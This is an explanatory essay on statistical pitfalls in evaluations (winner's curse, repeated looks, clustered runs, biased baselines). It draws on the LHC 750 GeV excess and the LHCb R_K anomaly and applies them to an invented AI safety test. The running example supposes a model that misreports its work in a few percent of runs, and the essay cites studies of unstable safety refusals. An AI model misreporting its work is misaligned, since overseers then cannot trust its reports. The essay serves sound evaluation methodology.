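Neither ATLAS (Lenzi, *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016) nor CMS (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016) found a significant excess near 750 GeV in the new data. The largest excess that remained in the ATLAS data between 700 and 800 GeV had a local significance of 2.3 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma. *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017) reported no significant deviation in 36.7 inverse femtobarns of data.

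Unlike the small replications in the last section, this one was large enough that its failure was evidence against the signal. Even if the true signal had been half as large as it looked, the expected significance in the new data would have been nearly 5 sigma for the two experiments combined.

The forecast was calculated correctly, but its input was the tallest peak in a search over a wide range of masses and widths. Because the peak was chosen for its height, the winner's curse applied in full. Starting from the global 2.1 sigma would not have fixed this, because a trial factor corrects the p-value but not the estimated size of the signal. Small measurement errors may also have contributed to the peak. When ATLAS reprocessed the 2015 collisions with slightly better software, the local significance fell from 3.9 to 3.4 sigma before any new data came in. A safety team might see a similar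 drop if it had a slightly better judge score the same 400 transcripts.

### Testing the same place again

A team needs no trial factor for a new sample if it tests only the place it chose using the old one. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, checked this with simulated data divided into 25 bins. When they chose the bin with the largest excess, the p-values were much too small if they tested it on the same data, but correct if they tested it on another sample.

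When the total amount of data is fixed, the second sample has to be taken from the first, which makes a real signal harder to find. A common compromise is to split the data into five parts, choose the bin using four of them, test it on the fifth, and rotate. Hein and colleagues found that this works fairly well for small excesses but still exaggerates large ones. A large fluctuation shows up in most of the parts, so the method keeps choosing the same bin and counts the same fluctuation again.

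A safety team can usually avoid this compromise by generating more runs. Screening 20 behaviours took 8,000 runs, but retesting misreporting takes only 400. If the remark affects nothing, the screening has a 15% chance of producing a result as striking as 16 flags, and the retest then has a 1.7% chance of reaching the 15 flags required. Both happen about once in 380 attempts. With a wide search, however, the team more often uses its retest on a fluke and leaves a real effect unexamined.

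However, the team has to test only misreporting. If it retested all 20 behaviours and reported whichever now looked worst, it would be starting a new search. In 2016 the largest excess in the new CMS data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Testing the same sample repeatedly as it grows also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a team tests its data at equal intervals, uses p < 0.05 each time, and stops at the first significant result. If there is no effect and the estimates are normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm is as follows.

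| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Looking at the results again as data come in raises the chance of a false alarm, and with no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. The increase is smaller than for 20 independent behaviours, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. In the example, if the team adds 400 fresh runs whenever the first 400 produce fewer than 15 flags, and then accepts 25 flags in all 800 runs as a positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 1.7% to 3.3%.

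Careful researchers also look at their data more than once. Micheloud and Held describe a project that replicated 21 social science experiments in two stages, stopping early if the first stage succeeded. The project's researchers mentioned no adjustment to their significance threshold.

### Stricter limits for planned looks

Medical trials often need to stop early, and statisticians have worked out how to allow it. In a group-sequential design, the researchers fix the number of looks beforehand and use stricter limits, chosen so that the false-alarm rate over all the looks together is 5%. Stuart Pocock's limits are the same at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's limits are very strict at first and relax later. For five looks, in sigma:

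| Fresh runs so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 800 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 1,200 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 1,600 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 2,000 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A fresh batch with 16 flags, at 2.40 sigma, would fall just short of Pocock's limit and far short of O'Brien and Fleming's. To keep 80% power, the maximum sample must be about 23% larger with Pocock's limits than with no early looks, but only about 3% larger with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's limits suit a team that especially wants an early answer about a large effect. Otherwise the O'Brien–Fleming limits are better, since they require little extra data if the study runs to the end.

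### Stopping when success has become unlikely

A team may also want to stop because the new runs look disappointing. This can't increase false alarms, though it can miss a real effect. Micheloud and Held calculate the chance that the replication will still succeed, given the data so far. If the team ignores the original result, that chance is

predictive power = Φ((t − 1.96√f) / √(1 − f))

where *t* is the significance so far and *f* is the fraction of the planned runs already done.

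Suppose the team planned 1,600 fresh runs and has 9 flags after the first 400, about 0.35 sigma above the expected 8. The formula gives a 23% chance of success. If the team instead assumes that the true rate is the original 4%, the chance is 99%, because the remaining 1,200 runs should then produce enough flags. Combining the original result with the new one, and allowing for the uncertainty in both, gives 60%.

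So the same 9 flags could justify stopping or continuing. Micheloud and Held recommend using predictive power for this decision, which rules out the 99% figure. The 60% figure is probably too high as well, because of the winner's curse. If the behaviour is dangerous, even a figure of 23% may be a good reason to do the remaining runs.

### Tests that allow a look after every run

Anytime-valid tests don't require the team to schedule its checks in advance. They keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level even if the team checks the results after every run and stops whenever it likes.

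One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the rate of flagged runs is 4%, at odds that would be fair if it were 2%. Each flagged run multiplies the money by 4/2 = 2, and each unflagged run multiplies it by 96/98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem of Jean Ville. The team can stop and reject the 2% baseline at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

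After 400 fresh runs with 16 flags, the gambler would have 2¹⁶ × (96/98)³⁸⁴ = 24 dollars, which is above the required 20. With 15 flags the gambler would have only 12 dollars, although an ordinary test planned for exactly 400 runs would accept 15 flags. If the true rate is 4%, the gambler would reach 20 dollars after a little over 400 runs on average.

The test depends heavily on the rate the gambler bets on. If the true rate is 3%, reaching 20 dollars takes more than 4,000 runs on average, and below about 2.9% the gambler tends to lose money and may never reach 20. The team can split the first dollar among several rates, such as 2.5%, 3% and 4%, and add up the winnings. The guarantee still holds, but a large effect takes somewhat longer to detect. If the team watches 20 behaviours this way, it should require 400 dollars instead of 20 for any one of them, to account for the number of places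 as well as the number of looks.

None of these methods protects against a wrong baseline. If the true rate without the remark is 2.5% instead of 2%, the gambler who bets on 4% has roughly a one-in-four chance of eventually reaching 20 dollars, even though the remark has no effect.

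## What counts as more data in an AI evaluation

The gambler's odds, like every calculation so far, also assume that the 400 runs are independent. Physicists can safely assume this about collisions, because each one involves a new pair of protons, unaffected by earlier collisions, and all of them sample the same process. Physicists can therefore describe how much data an experiment has with a single number, the integrated luminosity.

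The team ran the model 20 times on each of 20 tasks. If a task happens to elicit the behavior the judge looks for, the judge will flag many of its runs, and the twentieth run will add little to the first few. All 400 runs also use one model from one training process. So how much data the 400 runs provide depends on what the team wants to conclude from them.

### Which population the data sample

A team can add data in at least five ways, and each supports a different claim.

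| What the team adds | What varies | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same scenarios | The model's random choice of words | This model on these 20 tasks |
| New wordings of the same tasks | The phrasing | This model on these 20 tasks, however someone phrases them |
| New tasks | The situation the model is in | This model on tasks of this kind |
| Copies of the model trained with new random seeds | Chance events in training | This way of training a model |
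| Other models | Developers, data and training methods | Language models more generally |

The added data also has to be a fair sample. If the same few people write another 20 tasks, those tasks will probably leave out the same things as the first 20.

On the first row, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, says that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about "a universe containing only this prompt and model". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. The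 safety team presumably wants a generalized result, since nobody will give the model those 20 invented tasks in real use.

### Miller's two sources of variance

The usual starting point for the statistics is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited population of questions. The score on question *i* is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i

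where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the random variation from one answer to the next, with variance σ_i². If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its overall score is

variance = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K) / n

More questions reduce both terms, but more answers to the same questions reduce only the second. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6. Asking every question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

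Miller advises against removing the second term by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, though this seems to take less compute than repeating each question. At temperature zero, a model that would answer a true/false question correctly 60% of the time should answer it correctly every time, and one at 40% should always get it wrong. Every x_i becomes 0 or 1, and Var(x) triples to 1/4. Repetition could have averaged away the original noise, but it can't remove this added variance.

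Questions can also come in related groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for these:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the overall average. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the sum adds the product of their scores' differences from the average. The sum is near zero if the questions in a cluster are unrelated, and large if the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. In tests of Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

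### What the 400 runs are worth

In the invented example, each scenario is a cluster of 20 runs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios, or Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]). With *n* scenarios and *K* runs of each, the variance formula can be rewritten as an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision:

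effective sample size = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the team's 400 runs give as much information as about 83 independent ones. By the square-root rule, the 2.49 sigma falls to 2.49/√4.8, or 1.1 sigma. If the remark has no effect, a result at least this extreme should occur in about one batch in eight, instead of one in 120.

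Running the same scenarios more often hardly helps. As *K* grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 20/0.2 = 100.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size | Expected significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 95 | 1.2 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 333 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 250 | 2.0 |
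| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 5.0 |

Running each of 100 scenarios four times gives more evidence than running 20 scenarios any number of times. The earlier forecast of 5 sigma from 1,600 runs holds only if every run uses a new scenario.

For a rare behaviour, even a correlation of 0.2 means that the scenarios' rates differ a great deal. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the 16 flags should come from only about five of the 20 scenarios, compared with about 11 if the runs were independent. The team can therefore get a first idea of the problem by counting the scenarios with at least one flag.

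This analysis applies to a claim about tasks in general, for which the 16 flags give 1.1 sigma. If the team makes a claim only about these 20 tasks, differences between them no longer count as noise, and the significance rises to about 2.8 sigma. That figure holds only if the 2% baseline is right for these particular tasks, and the team took the baseline from earlier tests.

### Correlations measured in real tests

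The 0.2 is invented, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the correlation in two well-known tests. GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics questions, each turned into a template and filled with different names and numbers. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so a small mathematics model that could solve one version could usually solve the others. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.035.

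With 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A safety team could easily make the mistake of treating similar prompts as independent if it had a language model write 20 variations of each of its 20 scenarios. If those variations were as similar as the ones in GSM-Symbolic, running each of the 400 prompts once would give only about as much information as 27 independent runs.

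Qiu also tested whether a team can predict the loss of precision before running the evaluation. He estimated the correlation from 15 of the original questions and predicted that going from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure on the other questions was 3.52. The simple design effect gives 2.77, which is too low because the test has a limited number of templates. Drawing 100 different ones uses up a large share of them, so the 100-template score varies less than the formula assumes. Correcting for this matters little to a team that can keep inventing scenarios.

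The correlation is hard to estimate from the evaluation itself when there are few clusters. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly resamples whole clusters. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never covered it, because there was nothing else to resample. Qiu therefore recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. On SWE-bench Verified, published results from three earlier systems were nearly as good for this as results from ten. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across those systems, so one model's value is only a rough guide to another's.

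Other researchers treat a high intraclass correlation as desirable. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistently an AI agent performs, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to calculate how many runs are needed to distinguish agent configurations reliably. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *K* runs is Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ = 0.2, reaching the usual target of 0.8 takes 16 runs. The team's 20 runs per scenario are therefore about right for identifying which tasks provoke misreporting, but a poor way to estimate how common misreporting is.

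### Comparing the same scenarios with and without the remark

Pairing removes some of the noise that repetition can't. If two models, A and B, answer the same questions, the researcher can subtract their scores question by question, so that a hard question counts against both. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance and builds it into a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

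Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' average scores. The σ² terms are the random variation in each model's answers, divided by the number of answers per question.

For a difference of 3 percentage points, with ω² = 1/9 and no random variation, the formula gives 969 questions. Miller concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is meant to describe two models whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12, and so about 727 questions. The general advice still holds. In a second example, a test has 198 questions and the answers vary randomly. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5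 points, while unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

The safety team can pair its runs by also giving the model the same 20 tasks without the remark. Suppose it runs each task 20 times this way, and the remark doubles the rate of misreporting in every task, raising the average from 2% to 4%. If the team treats the two batches as unrelated samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is 0.8 sigma. Pairing by task reduces the standard error to 1.5 points and raises the result to 1.4 sigma. With unlimited repeats of each task, the paired comparison would reach 2.0 sigma and the unpaired one 0.9. The paired result would still depend on which tasks the team happened to write, because doubling adds more points to the rate in tasks where misreporting was already more common.

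### How much noise repetition can remove

In December 2025 Wang measured how large the two kinds of noise in Miller's formula are in practice, using millions of answers from models to individual questions from many tests. Prediction noise comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models with similar overall scores, prediction noise was usually larger. It was around twice as large as data noise on MATH500, a mathematics test for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question. It was about six times as large for two versions of a programming model trained from the same starting point, and averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error in that comparison to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

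Pairing explains why this appears to contradict the advice to add scenarios rather than repeats. The same questions are hard for similar models, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes most of the data noise and leaves mainly prediction noise, which repeats can reduce. In the paired version of the example, a single run of each task would give 4.9 points of prediction noise and 1.0 of data noise, so the first few repeats are very useful and only later ones are wasted. The team's original comparison is with an assumed 2%, so it has no pairing to remove the data noise.

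Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis ignores clustering, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for misbehaviour. Wang also warns against the common machine learning habit of judging noise by how much a score moves during training. The model answers the same questions each time, so those movements contain no data noise.

### Ten passes through the same 500 tasks

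The largest study of variation between runs has the same limitation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single pass, which could easily be luck.

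Setting the temperature to zero didn't make repeated attempts identical. In theory it should, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and these grow. In one case, two attempts at the same task matched for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and failed, while the other continued with a plan to look through the source code more broadly and succeeded. For one model, zero temperature also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, which is a good reason to test a model at the temperature its users will have.

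Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power at p < 0.05 takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run is a full pass of 500 attempts, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts. For the combination with the lowest standard deviation, two runs would be enough to detect a 2-point improvement.

Because the tasks never changed, nine passes can show only that one agent is better on those 500 tasks. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this limits the data. One combination solved 34.4% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which implies that differences between tasks accounted for about half the variance in its outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, its 5,000 attempts provide about as much information as 900 independent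 ones, and more passes could not raise that number above 1,000.

### Repeated tests of refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) applies repeated sampling to safety. Larsen gave each of four small open models the same 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew responses with different labels.

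For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label from all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, so a test with one sample per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. The misclassified share was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.0 when single responses were compared with the majority of five at the same temperature. Some of this variation comes from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

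The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A team that happened to include more copyright requests would get a very different result, and repeating the same prompts would not reveal this.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used fewer prompts and more repeats. He gave four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, first three times each at temperature zero, then 20 to 100 times each at several temperatures. With three samples, 82% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 samples. With repeated sampling, models with similar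 benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

Broadwater concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate the number of prompts that can fail. If a prompt fails 4% of the time, all three samples in a three-sample test will pass 88% of the time, and all 50 in a 50-sample test will pass 13% of the time. But the average failure rate over many prompts is not biased, because even one sample per prompt gives the right rate on average.

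Larsen's 7.5% describes only the majority label for each prompt, which can hide rare behaviour. A model that misreports its work in 4% of runs would be labelled honest in nearly every scenario, so a team that kept only the majority labels would miss the misreporting. For a rare but dangerous behaviour, the team should report the rate. Repeating each prompt many times is worthwhile if the team wants to know which prompts are dangerous, or if an attacker could keep asking. Larsen estimates that among prompts that ever produced full compliance, half would do so within about two attempts.

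### Intervals for small samples

The effective sample sizes in these examples are often below 100, where the usual formulas become unreliable. Most error bars in AI research rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the resulting intervals contained the true score. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors are serious only in the tails of the distribution, but a claim of 3 or 5 sigma depends on those tails.

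The problem is worst for rates near 0 or 1. If a scenario has no flags in 20 runs, the ordinary formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved that the model never misreports there. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of independent runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For no flags in 20 runs, the formula gives 0% to 16%. For 16 flags in 400 independent runs, it gives 2.5% to 6.4%, which excludes the 2% baseline. If the team uses the effective sample size of 83, a rough but reasonable adjustment, the interval widens to between 1.4% and 10.6% and includes the baseline. With the same effective sample size, the ordinary formula would give −0.2% to 8.2%, which includes impossible negative rates.

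Miller's clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, and they need many clusters to be accurate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. The model estimates the overall rate and the spread between clusters together, so it accounts for uncertainty about the correlation within clusters instead of fixing it at a value such as 0.2.

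That comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because its assumptions matched the process that generated the simulated data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that process, the method still generally did no worse than the standard formulas. But it starts by treating every overall rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which is a strange assumption when the misbehaviour rate in earlier tests was 2%. With only 20 scenarios, and perhaps five that contain any flags, the starting assumption could noticeably affect the answer, so the team should try several and report how much the interval changes.

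## A physics forecast defeated by a misjudged background

New scenarios and better intervals help the team only with random variation. If the assumed baseline is wrong, more runs of any kind will repeat the error. In one well-documented case, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had a suggestive result and forecast that more data would turn it into a discovery. They later traced much of the signal to a background they had underestimated.

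The experiment was LHCb, which studies particles that contain b quarks. One of these, the B⁺ meson, decays into a kaon and either two muons or two electrons roughly once in a million decays. The ratio R_K is the rate of decay to muons divided by the rate of decay to electrons. In the Standard Model, the forces involved act equally on muons and electrons, so R_K should be 1.00, with an uncertainty of about 0.01. Theorists can't calculate either rate nearly as precisely, but the difficult part is the same for both and cancels in the ratio. A value clearly different from 1 would be strong evidence of an unknown particle or force.

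### The forecast of 5 sigma

In 2014 LHCb measured R_K as 0.745 using 3 inverse femtobarns of data, 2.6 sigma below the prediction. *Future prospects for exploring present day anomalies in flavour physics measurements* (Albrecht, Bernlochner and colleagues, 2017) estimated what the experiment would find with 8 inverse femtobarns. The newer collisions had more energy and produced b quarks more often, so the paper compared the data sets by their number of b-quark pairs instead of their luminosity. LHCb had 0.3 trillion pairs in the first data set and expected 1.1 trillion in the larger one.

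The square-root rule reproduces the forecast by Albrecht and colleagues. The 2014 measurement had a total uncertainty of about 0.090, averaging the upward and downward uncertainties. The larger data set should reduce this by a factor of √(1.1/0.3) = 1.91, to 0.047, close to the published forecast of 0.046. If R_K stayed at 0.745, it would then be 0.255/0.046 = 5.5 sigma below 1, consistent with Albrecht and colleagues' statement that the significance would exceed 5 sigma in that case.

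Multiplying the original 2.6 sigma by 1.91 gives only 5.0. The 2014 uncertainty was larger upward, towards 1, than downward, and averaging the two made the forecast slightly optimistic.

Albrecht, Reichert and van Dyk (2018), in *Status of rare exclusive B meson decays in 2018*, also expected LHCb to confirm or rule out many of the anomalies in such decays as it collected more data.

| | Data (inverse femtobarns) | R_K | Distance below 1 | Significance |
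|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, 2014 | 3 | 0.745 | 0.255 | 2.6 |
| Forecast, 2017 | 8 | 0.745 (assumed) | 0.255 | above 5 |
| Measurement, 2021 | 9 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 3.1 |
| Measurement, 2022 | 9 | 0.949 | 0.051 | about 1 |

The forecast predicted the uncertainty well but overestimated the distance from 1. The predicted uncertainty was 0.046, and the actual uncertainty was about 0.043 in 2021 and 0.047 in 2022. In units of the predicted uncertainty (sigma), the expected distance was 5.5, but the measured distance was about 3.3 in 2021 and 1.1 in 2022.

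Chance could explain the first loss, because the measured value of R_K rose by 0.101 between 2014 and 2021, only slightly more than the 2014 measurement's upward uncertainty of 0.097. The winner's curse also made some move towards 1 likely.

In *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays*, the LHCb Collaboration (2021) described the 3.1 sigma result as evidence that the forces treat electrons and muons differently, and said that confirmation would need independent evidence from many sources. Part of that confirmation seemed to exist already, because the data from 2017 and 2018, which LHCb had not used before, agreed very well with the older data (the comparison had a p-value of 95%).

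The second loss can't be due to new data, because LHCb reanalysed the same 9 inverse femtobarns. It released the new analysis in 2022 and published it in a short paper, *Test of lepton universality in b → sℓ+ℓ− decays* (2023), and a long one, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2023).

### Hadrons mistaken for electrons

Muons are easy to recognise because they pass through the whole detector with little disturbance. Electrons radiate away much of their energy and are harder to reconstruct, as Lancierini (2021) explains in *Updated measurement of R_K at LHCb*. Pions and kaons are also sometimes misidentified as electrons. Each mistake can add a false event to the electron count, which is the denominator of R_K, and so lower the ratio just as a new force that favoured electrons would. False events would have to add about 12% to the electron count to lower R_K from 0.949 to 0.846.

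Under the requirements used in 2021, about 1.5% of pions and 1.2% of kaons passed as electrons. For the data recorded from 2015 onwards, the new requirements reduced these rates to about 0.8% and 0.2%, but also rejected roughly a tenth of the genuine electron decays. This change alone raised R_K by 0.064.

Some hadrons still passed the strict requirements, so LHCb estimated their number from the data. It selected events in which at least one supposed electron had failed those requirements. Most of these events contained misidentified hadrons. LHCb then used misidentification rates measured on known pions and kaons to calculate how many similar events would have passed. Including this background in the fit raised R_K by a further 0.038.

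The two corrections add up to 0.102, and the measured value rose by 0.103. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the stricter requirements also changed which genuine events LHCb counted, a random effect with a standard deviation of 0.033. But chance alone would rarely produce a shift of 0.103, about three standard deviations.

The 2021 paper had given a total systematic uncertainty of about 0.013, so the error was roughly eight times that. LHCb had considered misidentified hadrons and judged them negligible. In one such background, a B meson decays to a kaon and two pions, and the detector misidentifies both pions as electrons. If each pion has a 1.5% chance of being misidentified, both are misidentified in only about one in 4,400 of these decays.

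Many other decays can look like the rare decay if the detector misidentifies just one particle. For example, a B meson can decay to a kaon, a charged pion and a neutral pion, and the neutral pion can then produce a real electron and positron. If the detector misses one of that pair and mistakes the charged pion for an electron, the event looks like the rare decay with some energy missing. Physicists don't know how often many of these decays occur. When LHCb simulated a representative selection, each contributed a negligible amount, but the data showed that the total was not negligible. A hundred backgrounds that each add 0.1% to the electron count would together add 10%.

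### Why the control measurements passed

LHCb had checked its method carefully. Its main concern was efficiency, the share of genuine decays that the detector finds, which is much lower for electrons than for muons. To deal with this, it compared each rare decay with a common one that leaves the same particles in the detector. In the common decay, the B⁺ meson produces a kaon and a J/ψ, a particle that decays to muons and electrons equally often to within 0.4%. R_K is then a double ratio:

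R_K = (rare muon decays / J/ψ muon decays) / (rare electron decays / J/ψ electron decays)

Here each count is corrected for efficiency. If LHCb overestimates its efficiency for electrons by 5%, both electron counts are too low by the same factor and the error cancels.

The J/ψ decays also provide a test, because their muon rate divided by their electron rate should be 1. In 2021 LHCb measured 0.981 ± 0.020. A second test replaced the rare decay in the double ratio with decays involving another particle, the ψ(2S). The result should again be 1, and LHCb measured 0.997 ± 0.011.

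These tests were sensitive to errors in efficiency but could hardly detect a small number of false events, because the control decays are so common. In the 2022 analysis, LHCb had about 1,190 rare electron decays and 719,000 J/ψ electron decays. Adding 140 misidentified hadrons to each sample would have increased the first count by 12% and the second by 0.02%, which is too small an increase for a test with a precision of 1 or 2% to detect.

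The new analysis passed the same tests, with values of 1.047 ± 0.024 for the J/ψ and 0.987 ± 0.007 for the ψ(2S). Both analyses passed even though their values of R_K differ by 0.103, so the tests couldn't have shown which one was right.

Other precautions failed for similar reasons. LHCb settled on its procedure before looking at R_K, which prevents physicists from adjusting an analysis towards the answer they want but doesn't reveal a background they have left out. It also divided the data by year, trigger and direction of the detector's magnetic field, and found consistent values. Every subset contained misidentified hadrons, so the values would be expected to agree whether or not the effect was real.

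Agreement between different measurements was also weaker evidence than it seemed. LHCb had found a low value for a related ratio, R_K*, which replaces the kaon with a heavier relative. That ratio also has electrons in its denominator, so hadrons misidentified as electrons would lower it too. The new value is 1.027, although LHCb attributes most of the change to chance and a much larger data sample.

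### How a fixed bias grows in significance

More data made the mistaken result look stronger because a fixed bias follows the same square-root rule as a signal. Suppose physicists expect *b* background events, but the true expectation is larger by a fraction δ, and there is no signal. With *k* times as much data, the false excess is kδb events. The random variation they expect in the background is √(kb), so for a small bias

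false significance ≈ kδb / √(kb) = √k × δ√b

An excess that becomes more significant at the predicted rate is therefore probably not a random fluctuation, but it could be either a signal or a bias.

In 2021 the bias in R_K was 0.102 and the upward uncertainty was 0.044, so LHCb should have expected a result about 2.3 sigma too low even if the true ratio is exactly 1. If the whole uncertainty had kept shrinking with the square root of the data, as the 2017 forecast in effect assumed, the same method would have reached 5 sigma without any real effect at about 4.7 times the data, or 42 inverse femtobarns. LHCb then planned to have collected 50 inverse femtobarns by the end of 2029. The forecasters expected larger data sets either to confirm the anomalies or to rule them out, but with this bias the data would have appeared to confirm an effect that may not exist.

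The 750 GeV excess, whose background physicists also disputed, was easier to settle because it was mostly a fluctuation and faded in new data.

The invented example has the same weakness. The table shows the significance the team should expect, if the runs are independent, when the remark has no effect but the model misreports its work in 2.5% or 3% of runs instead of the assumed 2%. It also includes a real effect for comparison.

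| Runs | No effect, true baseline 2.5% | No effect, true baseline 3% | Real increase from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 6,400 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 25,600 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 19.9 |

An error of half a percentage point in the baseline is almost invisible in 400 runs but looks like a discovery in 25,600. If nobody has allowed for this bias, the significance keeps growing as runs are added, whereas a stated uncertainty in the baseline would limit it.

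A fresh sample doesn't correct a misjudged baseline either. If the true baseline is 3% and there is no effect, a replication with 1,600 new runs still has about a 70% chance of being significant at the usual two-sided p < 0.05.

### Varying the electron identification

LHCb exposed the problem by repeating the fit without any allowance for misidentified hadrons while making the electron requirements stricter step by step. If electrons and muons really behaved differently, R_K should have stayed the same apart from random variation, because a stricter test doesn't change whether a decay really produced electrons. Instead, R_K drifted as the requirements tightened and levelled off only when they were strict enough to remove most of the hadrons. The level it reached agreed with the full analysis, which includes the estimated background.

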